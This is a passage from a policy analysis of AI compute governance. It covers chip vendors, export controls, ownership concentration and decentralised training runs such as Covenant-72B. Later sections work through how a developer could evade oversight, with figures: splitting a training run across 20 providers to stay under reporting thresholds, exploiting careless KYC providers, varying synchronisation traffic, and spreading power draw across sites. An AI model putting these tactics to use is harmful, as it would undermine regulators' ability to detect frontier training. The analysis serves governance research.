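Some of these difficulties shrink when operators start selling their chips. Once Google sells TPUs to outside data centres, the buyers also have records, and exports need the usual licences.

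### Where rules on operators still apply

A government's rules for operators on its own territory do not depend on who made the chips. California's threshold, for example, is 10²⁶ operations. Reaching it in 90 days at 34% utilisation would take about 16,400 Ironwoods or 38,000 H100s, assuming Ironwood is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

Checking a developer's total compute takes more work when the developer uses several kinds of chip, because a cloud provider has to estimate the operations for each kind separately. Software that identifies training runs from power use and network traffic would also need new examples for every chip design. Both requirements add work, but a company like Amazon already has to measure the use of its own chips to bill for it.

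The situation is different for operators abroad that use foreign chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. By peak speed, they would equal about 80,000 H100s, or less than 5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. They could still perform 10²⁶ operations in about 43 days at 34% utilisation, on the same assumption about 16-bit speed. It would probably take longer in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

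DeepSeek intends to use this data centre to run finished models, though The Standard (2026) reports that it will also train its next major model on Huawei chips. The United States could not demand customer records, order a pause or threaten to cut off the next shipment of chips in either case. The European Union could still apply its AI Act to a Chinese model offered in Europe, but that would not give it access to the data centre.

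The gap could spread beyond China if Huawei exports in volume. The Straits Times reports that the company is exploring Malaysia and Egypt. Epoch AI found no evidence of significant sales abroad when it compiled its ownership figures. Every chip Huawei exports also leaves one fewer for Chinese customers who are already waiting.

### Do export controls cause the diversification?

Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export controls strengthen the competitors they are meant to hold back. He called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, when Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in around four years. He said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to move faster (Silicon UK, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Hits Out At US Chip Export Controls*).

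The argument makes economic sense. A ban on American chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have to win, and their money pays for better designs. Those customers also have to adapt their programs to Huawei's software, which makes switching easier for later customers. Customers such as DeepSeek can tell Huawei which calculations their models use most, so Huawei can focus on making those faster. In time, Huawei may have a product good enough to sell abroad.

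Cambricon's results are some of the best evidence for Huang's argument. After the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in 2025, Cambricon's revenue rose more than fivefold in a year, and four large new buyers entered its top five customers. Epoch AI thinks the ban probably accelerated demand for Chinese chips. Cambricon's average price also rose by 26%, though this may partly reflect the end of a discount for ByteDance, its main customer in 2024.

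Nvidia's falling market share is weaker evidence for Huang's claim, because a ban on Nvidia's best chips lowers its share in China even if Chinese companies make no more chips than they would have anyway. To support the claim, someone would have to show that the controls increased Chinese output, which nobody can observe directly.

The Chinese government also has its own reasons to replace Nvidia. It has made doing so a priority since the first controls in 2022, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. The timing fits Huang's account of how the effort began. But Beijing has since told companies to avoid Nvidia's chips, and it restricted imports of the H200 after Washington allowed them, so lifting the controls now would probably not restore Nvidia's old position.

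Another reply is that more American chips would help Chinese AI laboratories immediately, whatever happened to Huawei later. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip Nvidia designed for China, would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

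Much of the disagreement depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or parts. It is currently short of parts. It raised prices by 60% and still could not meet demand, so extra customers can do little to raise its output in the near term. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit that output directly. Huang's argument is stronger over five or ten years, because higher prices and guaranteed customers pay for research and new factories. The remote-access rule of November 2026 will probably push more Chinese demand towards Huawei, and the company's output over the next few years should give some idea of how much demand matters.

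The dispute also concerns only part of the diversification. Google was working on TPUs eight years before the first export controls, and it can buy as many Nvidia chips as Nvidia will sell it. Its most likely motive for making TPUs is cost. Google claims that an Ironwood chip costs it about 44% less to own and run than a comparable Nvidia system. Because Google and Amazon supply far more computing power than Huawei and Cambricon, export controls cannot be the main reason for Nvidia's loss of share worldwide.

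### Keeping chip supply concentrated on purpose

Barnett wants governments to deliberately preserve the concentration of chip supply to keep open the option of restricting advanced AI later. Under this scheme, governments would track new AI chips from the factory and allow them only into monitored data centres. This is much easier with a handful of factories than with dozens, and the spread of chipmaking would be difficult to reverse.

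The main tool would be export controls on chipmaking machines. At a minimum, Barnett would allow these machines only into countries likely to comply with a future agreement on verification. Plants in Japan or the United States would presumably qualify. SMIC would qualify only if China seemed likely to join, and Barnett hopes for a US–China agreement.

Barnett's advice on manufacturing does not depend on Nvidia staying dominant. If Google, Amazon and OpenAI all have their chips made at TSMC, the number of factories to watch stays the same. A government could therefore encourage competition among chip designers and still follow that advice.

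Concentrated manufacturing has its own drawbacks. Buyers pay more when one company makes nearly all the packaging or all the extreme-ultraviolet machines, and an earthquake in Taiwan could interrupt supply everywhere. Countries without chip factories would remain dependent on those that have them, so some would build their own, as China is already doing. Barnett's policy might slow China's effort, but it would also confirm Beijing's concern about dependence.

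How long the policy could work depends partly on how AI chips are made. Barnett considers that someone may find a way to make them without enormous factories, which would leave far fewer machines worth controlling. This seems unlikely soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett still favours acting early, because nobody knows how many factories or untracked chips would be too many.

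## If operators multiply while chip supply stays concentrated

Chip making could stay as concentrated as Barnett wants while the chips spread to many more owners. Neoclouds, governments and ordinary companies would run them, and nearly all of these operators would still buy from Nvidia or another company whose chips TSMC makes.

Ownership has recently become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's figures, the five largest owners' share rose from 63% to 71% between early 2024 and the end of 2025. But if the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year throughout, from about 2.5 million H100-equivalents to 20 million over those seven quarters, the compute held by other owners also grew about sixfold, from roughly 0.9 million to 5.8 million. That absolute amount matters more than the share for a limit on training, because a few tens of thousands of stray chips could defeat the limit.

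### Who the new operators would be

The best sign of growth among neoclouds and other smaller buyers comes from Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers provided over 55% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, but about 53% in the quarter to January 2026, when sales rose 22%. If their share was 55% the quarter before, their purchases grew by about 18% and everyone else's by about 27%. A single quarter is too little data to establish a trend. Even if the five bought only half of all new chips from then on, they would still own 56% of the total at the end of 2026 and 52% a year later.

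Some of the neoclouds' growth also comes from renting chips to the same few users. CoreWeave rents chips to OpenAI and Meta, and Microsoft rents from neoclouds to serve its own customers. When a neocloud buys the chips, a rule on chip owners must cover more companies, but a rule on leading laboratories still covers the same ones.

Governments are buying chips too. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that states were investing in domestic computing capacity, and Barnett writes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, although most AI chips are in American data centres. There seems to be no good count of what states own. Epoch AI sorts chips by company rather than location. It also does not break down most of the chips held by smaller owners, which would include those in state-owned clusters.

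A government that runs its own compute is hard to supervise because it is usually its own regulator. Barnett thinks some states might stockpile chips if they saw a global limit on training coming, and might refuse to let anyone track chips in military data centres. Rivals would then have to guess how many chips those centres held.

AI laboratories may also buy chips instead of renting them. According to Epoch AI, both OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute. Each laboratory that does so adds only one operator, which is large and easy to find. But it also removes the cloud company that could have checked the laboratory's reports.

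### One training run, many places

A developer can also spread a single training run over several places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two versions that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the work across several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many participants contribute chips and no organisation is in charge.

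Developers already distribute frontier training across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would draw more than 800 megawatts on average, which would make it hard to hide, and a single company could still be held responsible for all of them.

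The method is becoming more practical. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the chips into groups that train independently and combine their results through a central synchroniser, without waiting for one another. In its tests, models trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, even when hardware kept failing.

Decentralised training would increase the number of operators the most, but its main difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, every copy of the model exchanges updates after each step over data-centre links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second, whereas a home connection uploads perhaps 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about 5,000 years if every update were exchanged at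 that speed.

The usual solution is to communicate less often and send less each time. Covenant-72B, a language model from the company Covenant AI, is the largest example with a published account of its compute. Its training went in rounds:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy alone for 30 steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each works out how far its copy has moved from the starting point, compresses the difference and uploads it.
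4. Everyone downloads the accepted differences and applies their average to the starting model, so that all have the same new copy.

For the compression, each participant sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers. It uses 14 bits for each one (2 for the value and 12 for its position) where an uncompressed number would take 32. That shrinks each upload by a factor of

(4,096 / 64) × (32 / 14) ≈ 146.

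Participants keep what they leave out of each upload and add most of it to the next one, so little information is permanently lost. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication over ordinary internet links, so the chips were busy about 94% of the time.

### How far behind the frontier?

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

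operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For Covenant-72B, that gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Operations | Fraction of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/3,900 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 | 6 × 10²² | 1/1,700 |
| Consilience 40B | 40 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1/350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/210 |

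At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute behind leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B left that gap largely unchanged. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on almost twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the two models were trained on different data.

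The company 0G Labs (2026) disputes that Covenant-72B was the largest such run, because it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. But its press release does not give the amount of text used in training. A larger model can take less computing to train than a smaller one if it learns from much less text, so the parameter counts alone don't show which run used more computing.

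Some training runs accept almost anyone. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days. At least 70 participants helped train Covenant-72B, with an average of 17 contributing at a time. The organisers expected each to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which few hobbyists would have. If all had the minimum, a full round of 20 participants had 5.8 million TPP, less than half of what a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies before its next shipment needs a licence.

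Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training grew about fivefold. At those rates, decentralised training would catch up in roughly five and a half years. Epoch doubts that the growth will last, because participants would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. A network with the same raw speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth some $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

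Decentralised training runs are much closer to legal thresholds than to the frontier, because the thresholds are fixed while the frontier keeps advancing. A network the size of Folding@home would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If decentralised runs did keep growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, one would pass that threshold in about a year and the American threshold of 10²⁶ in less than two.

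Splitting training across groups of chips also makes it less efficient. Going from one group to eight has about the same effect on the finished model as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates to a factor of about six for 10,000 groups, though nobody has tested the method at anything like that scale.

### How many operators a regulator must supervise

Suppose a regulator wants to supervise the operators of 90% of the world's AI compute. In one hypothetical case, five operators hold 16% each and twenty hold 1% each. In another, two hundred operators hold 0.5% each.

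| | Five large and twenty small | Two hundred equal |
|---|---|---|
| Operators to supervise | 5 + 10 = 15 | 180 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 5 × 16² + 20 × 1² = 1,300 | 200 × 0.5² = 50 |
| Size of each operator left out | 1% | 0.5% |

The regulator needs twelve times as many inspectors in the second case, assuming an inspection takes as long at a small operator as at a large one. Inspecting a small operator probably takes less time, but small operators are less likely to have staff who can answer the regulator's questions. The 180 operators would also be in many more countries, and some governments would not cooperate.

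Covering 90% may not be enough in either case. With a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 10% is 2 million, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The twenty operators left out in the second case would have 100,000 each.

A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation, or 38,000 at the 34% Heim and colleagues assumed. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so about 14,300 would be enough at 40%. Each of the two hundred operators could therefore do three such runs at once. The compute would have to be split equally among more than 600 operators before each had too few chips for one run.

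Spreading chips across more operators can increase the number of companies able to train a large model, at least while the total stock of chips is growing. With ownership as concentrated as it is now, many small owners do not have enough chips to train one.

### Which rules on operators suffer

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks weaken most, because a customer needs to find only one careless provider. Suppose each provider has a 2% chance of accepting a customer it should have refused, and the customer keeps applying until one accepts. The customer's chance of success is 1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26% with 15 providers and 1 − 0.98¹⁸⁰ ≈ 97% with 180. The real chances would not be independent, since good forgeries might fool every provider and providers could warn each other about refusals. But providers also differ in how careful they are, and a dishonest customer would start with the least careful.

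The customer could also divide its work to stay below a reporting threshold, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls compute structuring. Low-communication training makes this easier because a single training run can now be split across different companies' data centres.

Suppose a developer wants a model as good as one from a conventional run of 10²⁶ operations and spreads the work over 20 providers. By Epoch's rough rule, training across 20 groups of chips takes about 1.8 times as much compute, so each provider would see around 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a tenth of the American threshold and just below the European one. At $2 an hour for an H100, the run would cost about $250 million instead of $140 million. The extra $110 million would deter some companies but probably not a state.

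Regulators could look for providers whose chips exchange data with the same outside addresses. Kryś and colleagues think this might work, but only if the providers share information, and a customer could disguise the pattern. During the training of INTELLECT-1, participants synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and they could have varied the interval. An industry body could perhaps compare records from 15 providers each week, but this would be much harder with 180, many of them competitors in different jurisdictions.

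Limits on how fast chips can exchange data are also becoming less effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research showing that large-scale training can work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between groups of chips. Chips within each group still need fast links, so Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls take into account memory and networking within a machine.

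An increase in the number of operators weakens laws on developers less. California's law applies to a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, however many providers it uses, and the developer can add up its total even if nobody else can. A regulator still has to find the developer, which is easy when training takes 32,500 H100s and costs well over $100 million.

The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability is likely to fall. Barnett cites estimates that better training methods reduce the computing required by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, training a model as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation one would take about 3,600 H100s on the low estimate and nine on the high one, a range too wide to plan with. Leading developers would use the same methods and still train on very large clusters, so laws with a compute threshold would keep covering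 the most capable models. But those laws would gradually stop covering models with the abilities that worried legislators when they chose the threshold.

Decentralised projects could also escape the American laws because the RAISE Act and California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Kryś and colleagues, the most prominent start-ups in decentralised training had together raised about $145 million by mid-2025. The EU Act has no revenue minimum, but its enforcers would still have to decide who the developer of a communal model was.

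### Why vendors would matter more

A government that cannot supervise 180 operators may still be able to supervise Nvidia and Google, whose chips made up almost 90% of the AI compute shipped in the second quarter of 2026.

Their sales records would be the best available census of chips. Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry of AI chips, and most of the information would have to come from the vendors. To be useful, an entry would need the chip's serial number, its owner and the site where it is. Inspectors could then test the records against a simple balance:

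chips made = chips in service + in stock or transit + retired + missing.

No operator can fill in that equation alone. Even with two hundred honest operators, the regulator would need the vendor's total to know whether there was another.

Vendors can also make customer checks a condition of sale. The November 2026 rule does this for Chinese users of foreign data centres. A government could require the same checks on any customer with enough chips for a large training run, whatever its nationality, and vendors would pass the requirement on to all their buyers at once. This would not stop providers from being careless, but they would have something to lose by skipping the checks and a standard form for doing them.

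When chips are scarce, vendors decide who becomes an operator. For example, Nvidia's partner programme gave Megaspeed early access to new chips. CBS News reports that in November 2026 Nvidia announced limits on the types and quantities of chips that could go to foreign countries, and said it would adjust them over time. About 70% of all AI compute is less than a year old, so how vendors allocate chips this year largely determines who holds compute next year.

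Barnett would use this power to prevent dispersal. Governments would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, and those buyers would rent from large cloud companies instead. They could still use AI chips, and the chips would stay in a few places that are easy to track.

The drawback of Barnett's policy is that everyone else would depend on the hyperscalers. Kryś and colleagues list benefits of decentralisation that would be lost under it, including protection against a few companies having too much power and the chance to train on private data without handing it over. Nvidia would also have commercial reasons to object, since its largest customers design competing chips and it gains from having many smaller customers.

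### Sellers as supervisors

Nvidia gives up profit when it refuses a doubtful buyer. If a sale would bring a profit of $30 million and there were a one-in-ten chance that investigators would later trace the chips to a smuggler, a purely self-interested seller would go ahead unless it expected a penalty of more than $300 million. Nvidia announced the safeguards in November, as its chief executive was preparing to answer questions from Congress about chips that had reached China. The company also created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to him and the board.

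Chip scarcity weakens this objection. If every chip has several willing buyers, Nvidia can refuse one and sell to the next at about the same price, so it loses little money by being cautious. It would lose more if chips became plentiful. Market concentration also weakens the objection, because a buyer that Nvidia turns away has few other suppliers. A vendor with a tenth of the market and unsold stock would have much more reason to overlook a suspicious order.

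Resale is a harder problem. Even the first sale may not show who has the chips, since many of Nvidia's go to server makers and distributors. Epoch AI points out that vendors record revenue when they deliver to these intermediaries, which can be well before the final customer has a working cluster. Owners can later resell their chips without telling the vendor. Some also use them as collateral for loans, so if a neocloud went bankrupt, its lenders could seize thousands of chips and sell them to the highest bidder.

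A registry could require each new owner to report the transfer, as many countries do for cars. Honest owners would probably comply if vendors refused repairs and software updates for unregistered chips, but smugglers would not. Barnett notes that anyone relying on supply-chain or financial data may miss smuggled chips if there are no formal records of them.

Even a perfect register would contain little information about how chips are used. It could show that ten companies had 5,000 H100s each, but not that all ten were working on one model. A vendor that suspected this could stop supplying the ten companies, but that would also hurt all their other customers. Sales records are most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. The inspectors would still need a legal right to enter, and in many countries the American government's only leverage would be the threat of withholding future chips.

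### If both disperse

In the remaining case, many suppliers sell chips to many owners. Chip buyers and cloud customers refused by one company can go to another, and no company has a complete list of chips. Governments would have to rely on the physical requirements of large training runs and on rules about finished models.

Electricity is the hardest of the physical needs to hide. The 32,500 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations would draw about 41 megawatts before cooling, regardless of who made or owned them. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. The Bahrain aluminium smelter, one of the most power-hungry facilities in the world, uses 1.6 gigawatts, and a grid operator would notice a new load of that size.

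Developers will probably keep building such sites as long as they can get the power. Epoch AI expects them to expand single data centres to several gigawatts before they spread a training run over many locations. The largest companies have little reason to train over the public internet, because they can afford more efficient options. Electricity use would therefore reveal most attempts to reach the frontier, at least by companies that are not trying to hide.

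Spreading a 41-megawatt training run over 20 sites would make it harder to detect, because each site would need only about two megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the strongest sceptical argument in the literature is that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to assemble enough chips to reach the frontier this decade, but a state could split a run among its own data centres, which would have far better connections than volunteers have.

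Barnett discusses several possible government responses: limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, monitoring smaller clusters, asking internet providers to look for the regular traffic of a split run, and assigning the search to intelligence agencies. Memory limits would work better against methods like Covenant-72B's, in which every participant holds the whole model, than against Pluralis, which divides the model so that each graphics card holds only a part. Monitoring smaller clusters would make the scheme more thorough but also more intrusive, because it would cover universities and ordinary businesses.

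Today's decentralised runs also rely on some central points. In Covenant-72B, a validator chose which contributions to accept, and participants exchanged them through storage from Cloudflare, an American company. A court could have ordered Cloudflare to close the accounts. According to Kryś and colleagues, nobody had built a fully decentralised system as of mid-2025, though some start-ups say they aim to.

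Rules on models, such as the EU's on testing and withdrawal, do not depend on who made or ran the chips. They work best before the model's parameters leave the developer's control. Barnett notes that the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which a 500-megabit-per-second connection can copy in under five hours. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted. In a training run like Covenant-72B's, every participant already has the model when training ends, so regulators may have no chance to act before release.

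Large-scale use of a released model is still easier to limit than small-scale use. A single copy needs only a few GPUs, so a determined group could run it privately even if that were illegal. But serving the model to millions of people, or running thousands of copies at once, would require a large data centre.
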